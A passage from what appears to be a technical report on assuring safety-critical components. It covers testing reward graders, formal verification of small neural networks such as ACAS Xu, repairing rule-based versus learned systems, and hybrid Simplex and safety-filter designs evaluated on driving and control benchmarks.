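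The next test is a component swap in which each grader trains a copy of the same model, with the same questions and number of steps. At regular intervals, a more reliable reference grader should recheck a random sample of the answers that earned reward. If it finds no errors in 300 of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of accepted answers that are wrong at that point. The testers should also sample rejected answers, since a rise in $g$ would not show up in the accepted ones. If the reward rises while the reference score stays level or falls, they should stop the run and read the answers.

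One training run per grader is not enough to detect failures that occur with only some random seeds. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their seeds. A developer would have had an even chance of missing the problem with one run and a one-in-eight chance with three.

After training, testers should compare the models on new questions with a grader that was not used in training. In mathematics, this can mean carefully checking answers against reference answers. In medicine, it should include experts who judge some of the answers without the rubric. Testers should report results for the last version of each model as well as the best one, because reporting only the best can hide a collapse in performance later in training.

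Developers should also train one copy of the model with random rewards as a baseline. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without that baseline, a developer might have credited a useless grader with most of the improvement that correct rewards produced.

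## Proof, inspection and repair as evidence

Simulated encounters, road miles and training runs sample a component's behaviour. Engineers can also learn about a component without sampling, by reading its code, tracing it to requirements or proving what its output must be. These methods have a longer record with written rules, but they now work for small neural networks too. Many engineers expect rules to be easier to repair, but the evidence for that is weaker.

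### Tracing, coverage and proof for rules

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the verification of conventional software into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code without a requirement behind it does no harm. A program may contain such code because its developers installed a whole library to get a few trigonometric functions.

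Engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement. A requirement without code points to a missing feature, and code without a requirement needs a justification.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have run. The simplest version counts the lines that ran. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires a stronger version, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), for code whose failure could be catastrophic. The tests must then show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

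Take a simplified TCAS rule that issues an advisory when (A or B) and C are true. A means that range tau is below its threshold, B that the aircraft are within the distance threshold, and C that the vertical test passes. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | False | True | No |
| 3 | False | True | True | Yes |
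| 4 | True | False | False | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so changing A alone can change the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. If a programmer typed "and" instead of "or", tests 1 and 3 would produce no advisory, which would expose the mistake.

Tests with full coverage can still miss errors. If the programmer typed a threshold of 35 seconds instead of 25, all four tests would pass unless one of them used a tau between those values. Coverage also cannot reveal that a rule is missing, such as the lane-change rule that PDM-Closed lacks, because there is no code to exercise.

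A formal proof covers every input. In the example, the formula guarantees that no advisory occurs when C is false. The logic in a real system has too many states to check by hand, so engineers use software to check them systematically. Katz and colleagues list several formal methods applied to collision avoidance, including models that combine continuous aircraft motion with discrete decisions.

A proof that a component meets its requirement is only as useful as the requirement itself. The calculation for TCAS's old "Adjust Vertical Speed" advisory was sound, and proving it correct would not have revealed that some pilots would respond the wrong way.

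### Bounding the output of a network

Each neuron in a typical small network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Consider a network with one input $x$, two neurons and one output $y$:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

Suppose engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 for any $x$ from −1 to 2. A verifier (a program that proves properties of networks) can start by bounding each neuron separately. Over this range, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between −1 and 2. This upper bound is too loose to prove the property. It combines $h_1=2$ with $h_2=0$, which cannot happen together, because $h_1$ is 2 only when $x$ is 2, and $h_2$ is then 1.

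The verifier therefore splits the problem according to which neurons are active:

| Range of $x$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | Inactive | Inactive | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | Active | Inactive | $x$ |
| 1 to 2 | Active | Active | $x-(x-1)=1$ |

The output never exceeds 1, which proves the property for each of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the property were false, the search would eventually find an input that violates it, and engineers could confirm the violation by running the network on that input.

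Proof is difficult because the number of cases can double with every neuron. The best current tools carry linear bounds through the whole network and split a case only where the bounds are too loose.

The example also shows why coverage of network code is weak evidence. Two tests, $x=-0.5$ and $x=1.5$, run every line and put each neuron in both states. Suppose training had produced $y=h_1-3h_2$ instead, and $y$ must stay between 0 and 1.5. Both tests give $y=0$ and pass, but $x=2$ gives $y=-1$. The same few lines of multiplication and addition run whatever the parameters are, so running them reveals very little about the behaviour the parameters produce.

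### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for large drones, and it can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Its table for turns took up more than two gigabytes, too large for much of the avionics hardware of the time. In research that began in the mid-2010s, its developers trained neural networks to approximate the table, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000.

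There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 need about 2.4 megabytes. A network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

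In 2017 researchers at Stanford University published a verifier called Reluplex and tested it on these networks. It extends a standard algorithm for linear constraints and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. Splitting every neuron in a network of 300 could require up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$. The researchers checked ten properties. One is that a network never selects "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Another is that it selects a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

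Some of these checks took seconds, others took days, and a few did not finish. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools have become faster. The contest allows 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a property and a network. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47.

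Violating a property is not always dangerous. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Violating it might cause an unnecessary turn but is unlikely to cause a collision.

The proved properties can also be narrower than they sound. The property about an intruder straight ahead applies only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, so a turn could hardly help. The proof rules out an absurd output, but an advisory has to come much earlier to prevent a collision.

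### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. By 2026, the competition had grown to eleven teams and 24 main benchmarks. That year's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main tasks, or 94%. However, nearly a third of those tasks involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

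| Task | Parameters per network | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Image recognition, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image networks trained to be provable | Not listed | 38 of 60 |

The organisers deliberately favoured hard cases in the last two benchmarks, so these shares underestimate what the tools can do on average. For the last one, a researcher first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and only 5% remained unsolved. One of the six networks labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the tool could prove for 66.0% that no change of up to 2/255 in any colour value would alter that label.

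The National Academies describe verification as "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models and consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The 2026 results do not overturn that judgement, because most of the image benchmarks still use small pictures and modest networks. VGGNet-16, an exception with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values per picture, accounts for only 18 of the 3,373 main tasks.

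Proof is limited by what engineers can specify, as well as by size. They can write a property for ACAS Xu in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but for a camera they would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, which nobody knows how to do. Researchers therefore prove that small changes to particular images do not alter the label. The National Academies point out that changes in the weather matter more in most applications and often cannot be described as simple changes to pixels.

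A failed proof is also weak evidence against a network. One benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but is harder to verify. A verifier may time out on the rewritten version, even though it is no less safe than the original.

Verifiers can make mistakes too. In the main contest, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN gave only one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, even though its developers built it in two months with the language model Claude. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the tool or whoever wrote it.

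Rounding is another reason to doubt a proof. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that a result very close to the boundary of a property can change with the software that runs the network. A developer relying on a proof should therefore leave a margin larger than the possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding on the target computer.

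### Weighing a proof against a failure rate

A proof shows that a stated property holds for every input in a region, under the assumed model. It doesn't cover failures that nobody thought to specify. A measured failure rate includes those, but only as they occur under the sampled conditions.

The model that a proof assumes can be a major limitation. In one competition benchmark, tools check whether a network can keep a small drone stable. Many verifiers struggle with the real equations of flight, so the benchmark replaces them with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation, and someone still has to show that the real drone behaves similarly.

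Even a strong proof may lower the upper bound on a component's failure rate less than expected. Suppose engineers run 3,000 random tests on a component without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% by the rule of three. They also prove that the component cannot fail within a region that makes up 90% of its use. About 300 of the tests fell outside that region, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate there. Since that part makes up a tenth of the component's use, the overall bound is still 0.1%.

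The benefit comes from moving the tests. If a share $r$ of use falls in the proved region and all $n$ tests take place outside it, the overall bound is

$$p\le(1-r)\,\frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 failure-free tests in the remaining 10%, the bound drops to 0.01%. The calculation requires a property that rules out every relevant failure, and the ten ACAS Xu properties do not do this. It also depends on $r$, which engineers have to estimate from data on actual use.

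When two components have different kinds of evidence, a comparison should consider whether the proof rules out the failures that matter. Suppose component A fails in 20 of 100,000 encounters and component B in 30, and engineers have proved that B never turns towards an intruder in a certain region. If the encounters are a representative sample, B's failure count already reflects any benefit of the proved behaviour, so the proof is no reason to rate B higher in those conditions. The proof adds most where the sample has little data, such as on encounters too rare to appear among the 100,000.

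Inspection can also support a claim about future failures. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that starts with the engineers' confidence $c$ that a component has no faults at all. Let $s$ be the chance that a faulty component would survive $n$ hours of testing, assuming a constant failure rate. After $n$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $10n$ is

$$\frac{c+(1-c)\,s^{11}}{c+(1-c)\,s}$$

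Nobody knows $s$, so the cautious choice is the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. With $c=0.95$, that chance is at least 96%. With $c=0.5$, it is at least 59%, and with $c=0$ there is no useful lower limit. Most of the assurance comes from inspection, since 95% confidence that there are no faults already implies at least a 95% chance of survival before any testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand current learned components well enough to justify such confidence. The ACAS Xu results support this view more than they might seem to, because proving ten properties is far from showing that a network has no faults. But the known failures of TCAS show that written rules do not automatically justify a high value of $c$ either.

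### Are rules easier to repair?

The argument for rules is that an engineer can find the faulty line and change it without changing anything else. In a network, one parameter may affect many outputs. In the two-neuron example, suppose the output at $x=2$ should be 0.5 instead of 1. Changing the formula to $y=h_1-1.5h_2$ corrects this output but also changes the output for every other $x$ above 1, while a written exception for $x=2$ would change only that output.

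This argument often fails in larger systems such as TCAS, where the rules interact and even small changes need extensive analysis. An advisory also changes the aircraft's paths, so editing one rule can change which rules apply several seconds later.

ACAS X makes one part of the process easier. According to Katz and colleagues, manufacturers previously had to translate a complex set of rules into code, but can now install an update by loading a new table. The other steps of a repair remain:

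| Step | TCAS rules | ACAS X table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Read the rules that applied | Examine the costs and the model | Look for a pattern in the failures |
| Make the change | Edit a rule or threshold | Change a cost or the model and recompute | Change the data or reward and retrain |
| Look for side effects | Repeat the simulations | Repeat the simulations | Repeat the simulations |
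| Install | Revise the code | Load a new table | Load new parameters |

Recomputing the table takes only minutes and loading it is easy, but someone still has to show that the new table is better than the old one. Katz and colleagues name the burden of repeating this validation after every change as one difficulty of the 15-month tuning. Flight tests also led to changes. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns, and a later nine-month evaluation across the United States showed that the traffic advisories and the tracking software needed adjustment.

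Retraining can fix some cases and break others. In grader experiments by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning made one language model more accurate on fixed answers but easier to fool. The National Academies warn more generally that small changes to data, parameters or configuration can have very large effects on a system.

Rules can have the same problem. Hallgarten and colleagues added a lane-change rule to the IDM planner. In 30 scenarios, the rule led to about 16 successes and six new collisions, or roughly 0.4 new collisions per fix. A collision is much worse than missing a lane change, so the rule may have reduced safety even though it fixed more cases than it broke.

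*New failures per fix* is a useful measure for both kinds of component:

$$\text{new failures per fix}=\frac{\text{cases that passed before and fail now}}{\text{cases that failed before and pass now}}$$

A value below 1 means fewer failures overall, but testers should count severe failures separately. They should also calculate the value on cases that the repair team has not seen, since a team can easily avoid breaking cases it knows about.

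*Time to repair* should run from the first report of a failure until the corrected component is in service, with a separate figure for each step. For TCAS, the revised standard with the better reversal logic appeared in 2008, six years after the Überlingen collision, and European rules gave operators of existing aircraft until December 2015 to install it. Much of the delay came from testing, international agreement and retrofitting, which a learned component would also have needed.

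An experimenter could compare repairability directly by giving the same list of failures and equal budgets to a team maintaining rules and a team maintaining a network. The experimenter could record the time to repair, the number of new failures per fix, and how many failures return after later updates. Without such results, it is reasonable to believe that small, separate rules are easier to repair than a network, but this is unproven for rule systems the size of TCAS.

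Verification may help engineers check updates to networks. The competition's new format for writing properties can refer to more than one network, so engineers could use it to check whether a retrained network gives the same advisory as the old one throughout a region they did not intend to change. A proof that it does would be stronger evidence than a finite set of regression tests, at least for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu.

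Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and correcting faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are faulty and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime. This gain in safety depends on operators reporting failures promptly. TCAS and ACAS X help with reporting by broadcasting data on every resolution advisory, which researchers and regulators collect and study.

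### What guidance asks of learned components

Guidance for learned components shifts much of the inspection from code to data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, and specify and check the data sets. They must also analyse possible causes of unsafe outputs, assemble the evidence into a safety argument and monitor the component after release. It supplements the existing vehicle standards, which still apply to the rest of the system.

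The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls a similar approach *learning assurance*. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that the data represent those conditions. Applicants must keep the test data separate from the training data and show that performance carries over to new inputs. They must also verify the trained model again after converting it for the onboard computer, because the conversion can change its outputs. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this work into more formal specifications.

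The National Academies' recommendations are not binding, but they go into more detail about testing. The Academies recommend dividing the intended operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, with stricter error limits where the possible harm is greater. A separate team should collect the verification data and write its own requirements for that data. If several teams write data requirements independently and largely agree, that is some evidence that the requirements are sound.

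They also recommend tests for misleading correlations. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Testers can check for this by changing the background and seeing whether the answer changes. Other tests should show whether the component's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it recognises inputs unlike any in its training data.

That last ability is especially hard to verify. Testers can leave some unusual objects out of training and measure how many the component flags, but the result is valid only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones it meets later. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment, so developers have to keep collecting unfamiliar cases and retraining once the system is in use. Each update needs the same checks for side effects as any other repair.

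## Systems that combine both kinds

Engineers can't yet prove much about a large neural network, but they can place a small component that they understand well between the network and the machine it controls. This hybrid can be much safer than the network alone. The safety gain depends largely on whether the two parts fail in the same cases.

### The main arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a learned component proposes an output and a hand-written rule accepts or rejects it. The covering grammar for speech synthesis similarly limits the network to acceptable readings. A vehicle also needs a fallback for when the rule rejects a steering command, because it can't go without one.

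The *Simplex architecture*, as described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup when a safety violation is imminent. In Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

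The monitor can use simulation to decide when to switch. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses such a monitor for a pendulum that has to stay within one radian of upright. At each step, the monitor simulates the learned controller's action, followed by up to 100 steps under the backup controller. If the simulated pendulum leaves the permitted range, the backup takes over, so the learned controller acts only when the backup could still keep the pendulum within that range afterwards.

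Engineers traditionally had to prove in advance that the backup was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that proof with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. The traditional backup also stayed in control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the main network and retrain it on the situations that caused the switch.

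A selector, by contrast, compares a learned proposal with a rule-based one at every step and uses the better of the two. Mosaic, the driving planner described below, is a selector with an added check.

In the remaining arrangement, a learned part corrects a rule's output. PDM-Hybrid is an example, although its network's corrections never reach the simulated car's controls. A correction that does reach the controls is easier to approve if it is small. If a network can change a rule's steering angle by at most 2 degrees, engineers only have to show that every angle within 2 degrees of the rule's output is safe, whatever the network has learned.

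### The arithmetic of combined failure

A system with a check fails when the proposal is bad and the check misses it:

$$P(\text{failure})=P(\text{bad proposal})\times P(\text{check misses it}\mid\text{bad proposal})$$

Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path in one case in 1,000, and the check missed 1% of dangerous paths in a separate test on artificial examples. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected dangerous path in 100,000 cases, but this assumes that the planner's dangerous paths are as easy to detect as the artificial ones.

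They may be harder to detect if the planner and the check rely on the same camera. When the camera misses a pedestrian, the planner proposes driving towards the pedestrian and the check approves the proposal. If a fifth of the planner's bad proposals have this cause, the check misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 20.8% in total. The system then fails in about 21 of 100,000 cases, 21 times as often as first calculated. Testers should therefore measure the miss rate on bad proposals from the planner they intend to use. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors for the two parts, because copies of a learned component tend to share its design faults.

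Mosaic reports how often two planners fail together. Its check rejected PDM-Closed's path in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37%. If these rejections were independent, the check would reject both paths in about 3 of the 166,806 steps. Le Large and colleagues counted 197, about 70 times as many. Some traffic situations are hard for any planner, and a dangerous situation usually lasts for several steps.

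Shared failures also limit what a selector can achieve. Suppose planners A and B each fail in 5% of cases, including 2% in which both fail. Even a perfect selector fails in that 2%, because neither proposal is good. If the failures were independent, both planners would fail in only 0.25% of cases. A real selector also makes mistakes in the 6% of cases where only one planner fails. If it picks the wrong planner in a quarter of those, its total failure rate is 2% + 1.5% = 3.5%. Picking at random would give 5%, the same as using either planner alone.

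The floor applies when the selector chooses one planner for a whole case. A selector that can switch at every step may combine the first half of one planner's manoeuvre with the second half of the other's. This can produce a success in a case where each planner would fail alone, but if the two halves do not fit together, the selector can fail even when either planner would have succeeded.

### Mosaic

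At each step, Mosaic gets one path from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive's hybrid form. The shared check rejects any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current velocity. Mosaic gives each remaining path the score

$$S=S_{\text{collision}}\,S_{\text{road}}\,S_{\text{direction}}\,G_{\text{progress}}\times\frac{7S_{\text{time}}+5S_{\text{progress}}+2S_{\text{comfort}}}{14}$$

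where $S_{\text{time}}$ measures the time to a possible collision and $G_{\text{progress}}$ penalises standing still. All the terms lie between 0 and 1, so a path that leaves the road entirely scores zero however comfortable it is. Mosaic follows the path with the higher score and brakes in a straight line if the check has rejected both. PDM-Closed had the higher score in 28.8% of steps and FlowDrive in 18.6%. The rest were ties, which go to FlowDrive.

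On the Val14 scenarios in reactive traffic, each planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions and Mosaic had 16. To find out why, Le Large and colleagues removed the check and the selection in turn:

| Version | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive, original check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed, new check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
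| FlowDrive, new check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Selection without a check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| Selection with the new check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The new check accounts for the reduction in collisions. Each planner alone avoided collisions about as well as Mosaic when it used the check, while selection without the check led to 40 collisions. Selection improved the rest of the driving. It raised the score by 0.81 points over FlowDrive with the same check, equivalent to about nine scenarios, and reduced the number of zero scores from 23 to 17.

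However, the new check came with stronger emergency braking, which works at all speeds, not just below 5 metres per second, and brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4.05. From 10 metres per second, the car now stops in 6.3 metres instead of 12.3. We can't tell from these runs how many collisions were prevented by better detection and how many by harder braking. A run with the new check and the old braking would separate the two effects. It would also help us understand how the system might perform on wet roads, where a car may be unable to brake at 8 metres per second squared.

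The drop from 25 to 16 could also be partly due to chance. Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions and judged ten to be unavoidable for any planner because of faults in the benchmark, such as a car that starts in a collision. If those ten occur with every planner, at most 15 collisions are specific to the single planner and at most six to Mosaic, and an exact McNemar test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.08. If all 16 are shared, nine collisions are specific to the single planner and none to Mosaic, and the p-value is 0.004. The drop from 40 to 16 is too large to be chance under either assumption.

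Four of the other six collisions came from the limits of the constant-velocity forecast and from noise in the detected positions. The other vehicle was at fault in the remaining two. Even a perfect check could therefore prevent only a few more collisions on this benchmark.

Mosaic's largest gain was on interPlan, where it scored 54.10 and the better of its two planners, FlowDrive, scored 44.05. Most of the difference comes from four of the eight scenario types:

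| Scenario type | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium traffic density | 61.20 | 41.00 | 62.01 |
| High traffic density | 61.72 | 38.62 | 63.02 |
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 53.63 | 78.42 | 86.16 |
| Crashed cars block the way | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.80 |

In the other four types, Mosaic was within three points of the better planner. Choosing the better planner for each type, with the results known in advance, would score about 49.6, so this choice alone could account for roughly half of the ten-point gain. Most of the rest comes from the scenarios with crashed cars, where each planner scored zero on its own but switching between them during the drive succeeded. There are only ten such scenarios, and Mosaic must have scored points in at least three.

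Switching did not help in the 15 Val14 scenarios in which the car follows another vehicle, where Mosaic scored 92.74, below both PDM-Closed (94.52) and FlowDrive (95.10). Mosaic's scoring formula also resembles nuPlan's metric, so part of its lead may reflect knowledge of the test, as with PDM-Closed. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the main weights, the score never fell below 93.85, which is still above the score of either planner with the same check. Lucky tuning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lead, but changing the weights does not show how a formula built on different principles would perform.

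### Ways of correcting an unsafe action

A safety filter changes a learned controller's action when the action is unsafe. In one of the few direct comparisons, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested three ways of doing this:

- *Replacement* substitutes a random safe action or the action of a backup controller.
- *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the original one.
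- *Masking* lets the controller choose only among safe actions in the first place.

The main task was to hold a simulated quadrotor steady while random disturbances pushed it. The researchers first computed a set of states that the quadrotor can always stay in if it takes the right actions and the disturbances stay within an assumed limit. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to is in the set. All the filters used the same set, so they differed only in how they corrected actions.

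These are the results for two standard training algorithms, PPO with continuous actions and TD3. A reward closer to zero is better:

| Correction | Reward, PPO | Actions changed, PPO | Reward, TD3 | Actions changed, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | – | −0.90 | – |
| Random safe action | −0.39 | 23% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Backup controller | −0.27 | 27% | −0.26 | 5% |
| Projection | −0.31 | 47% | −0.25 | 26% |
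| Masking | −0.43 | – | −0.16 | – |

The controllers without a filter had violation rates of 94% and 95%, and those with a filter had no violations. The best correction differed between the two algorithms, but replacement did best on average across the study's five algorithm variants. Hamilton and colleagues similarly found that switching to a backup trained better controllers than making the smallest possible correction.

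A filter can also reduce performance. With a version of PPO that chooses from a fixed list of actions, the unfiltered controller had no violations in 30 test episodes and a reward of −0.11, while the filtered controllers trained on the same reward scored between −0.13 and −0.34. However, by the rule of three, 30 episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to about one in ten. The filter guarantees no violations in any episode where the model holds and disturbances stay within its limits.

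Krasowski and colleagues got the highest average reward and the fewest interventions when they penalised the controller each time the filter changed an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why a penalty helps. Suppose the highest safe speed is 10 metres per second. Projection changes proposals of 12 and 20 to 10, so both earn the same reward and the controller can't learn that 12 was closer to the limit. The researchers call this *action aliasing*. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction makes 12 earn more than 20.

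They also compared treating the filter as part of the environment, so that the controller learns about it only from the results, with building it into the controller and calculating how each correction depends on the proposal. The built-in filter often did worse with TD3 when there was no remedy for aliasing, and some training runs never converged. Once a remedy was added, the better built-in version matched or beat the other arrangement on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Treating the filter as part of the environment and adding a penalty is therefore a sensible first choice.

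These guarantees depend on a correct model of the machine, and developers often have to estimate that model from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), filters that allowed for errors in the estimate met the required safety level, but were overcautious and earned less reward when data were scarce. Filters that used only the best estimate often earned good rewards but missed the safety level.

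### Crediting each part

When a hybrid system does well, its developers may credit the learned part for work that the rule did, or the reverse. To find out, they have to run the system with neither part, with each part alone and with both. For a planner and a check, "neither" means the baseline planner without the check. Suppose these are the collisions in 1,000 cases:

| | Without check | With check |
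|---|---|---|
| Baseline planner | 40 | 15 |
| Learned planner | 30 | 12 |

The learned planner prevents ten collisions without the check but only three with it, because the check already prevents most of the same collisions. The check prevents 25 collisions with the baseline planner and 18 with the learned one. Developers should report all four results, since any single figure for the contribution of learning depends on what else is in the system. Mosaic's published runs don't include a single planner driving without any check, so the effect of checking a single planner is unknown.

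Switching off a part after training can give the wrong answer if the other part has come to depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers and tested them with the safety monitor on and off. These are the average success rates for docking a simulated spacecraft, with PPO and a monitor that simulates the backup:

| Training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty for interventions | 92% | 34% |
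| Two dimensions, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty | 89% | 92% |

The monitor's apparent gain of 58 percentage points in the first row comes from controllers that had learned with the monitor present, some of which had never needed to learn how to stay safe. The fair comparison is with controllers trained without it. Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers trained with a penalty for breaking a safety limit, instead of a monitor, were consistently among the best when no monitor was present. How much controllers depended on the monitor also varied with the random seed.

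The share of steps on which the rule intervenes also helps show how much each part contributes. In one variant of a pendulum controller in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety monitor overrode the learned part on 80.6% of steps, so most of that system's behaviour came from its conventional backup, regardless of its overall score.

### What the safeguards cost

A check also rejects some good proposals, and the fallback can fail. Let $p$ be the probability of a bad proposal, $m$ the share of bad proposals that the check misses, $r$ the share of good ones that it rejects, and $b$ the probability that the fallback ends in an accident. The full failure probability is

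$$P(\text{failure})=p\,[\,m+(1-m)\,b\,]+(1-p)\,r\,b$$

For the earlier planner, $p=0.001$ and $m=0.01$. If $r=0.01$ and $b=0.02$, the check intervenes about 1,100 times in 100,000 cases, and about 1,000 of those interventions are needless. The system has 23 accidents, 20 of them after needless interventions, compared with 100 accidents without a check. Reducing $r$ to 0.001 would lower the total to five, whereas a check that missed nothing would barely change it. A car that makes a needless emergency stop may be hit from behind, so developers should test the fallback in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies.

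A second planner can reduce emergency stops by supplying an alternative plan. Mosaic, which runs both FlowDrive and PDM-Closed, braked hard in 0.12% of steps, compared with 0.31% for FlowDrive with the same check and 0.14% for PDM-Closed alone. The benefit therefore depends on which planner the developers start with. Mosaic took 2.0 seconds of computing per scenario, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive and 1.4 for PDM-Closed.

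Some systems avoid accidents but make little progress on their tasks. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) includes a baseline method that reached only 0–13% of its goals in a task with three agents and four obstacles, even with its safety filter on. The researchers had chosen the safety penalty that produced the fewest collisions, which probably favoured overcautious behaviour. Training with the filter in place can recover some of the lost performance. In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward fell when the controller trained without experiencing the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the controller learns to avoid needless overrides. But Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers trained with a filter can become dependent on it, which matters if the filter might ever be unavailable.

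The switch itself can be faulty. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car needs 35 metres, so switching at 30 metres is too late even if the backup works perfectly. With a single threshold, the system can also alternate rapidly between two controllers that give conflicting commands. Engineers can prevent this by setting separate thresholds, such as switching to the backup at 35 metres and back at 50. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control only when the system is both safe and stable.

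*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that each use needs its own design, so engineers can't simply copy a switching rule from one machine to another. Tests of the complete system should therefore include delayed switches, repeated switches and a failure of the monitor.
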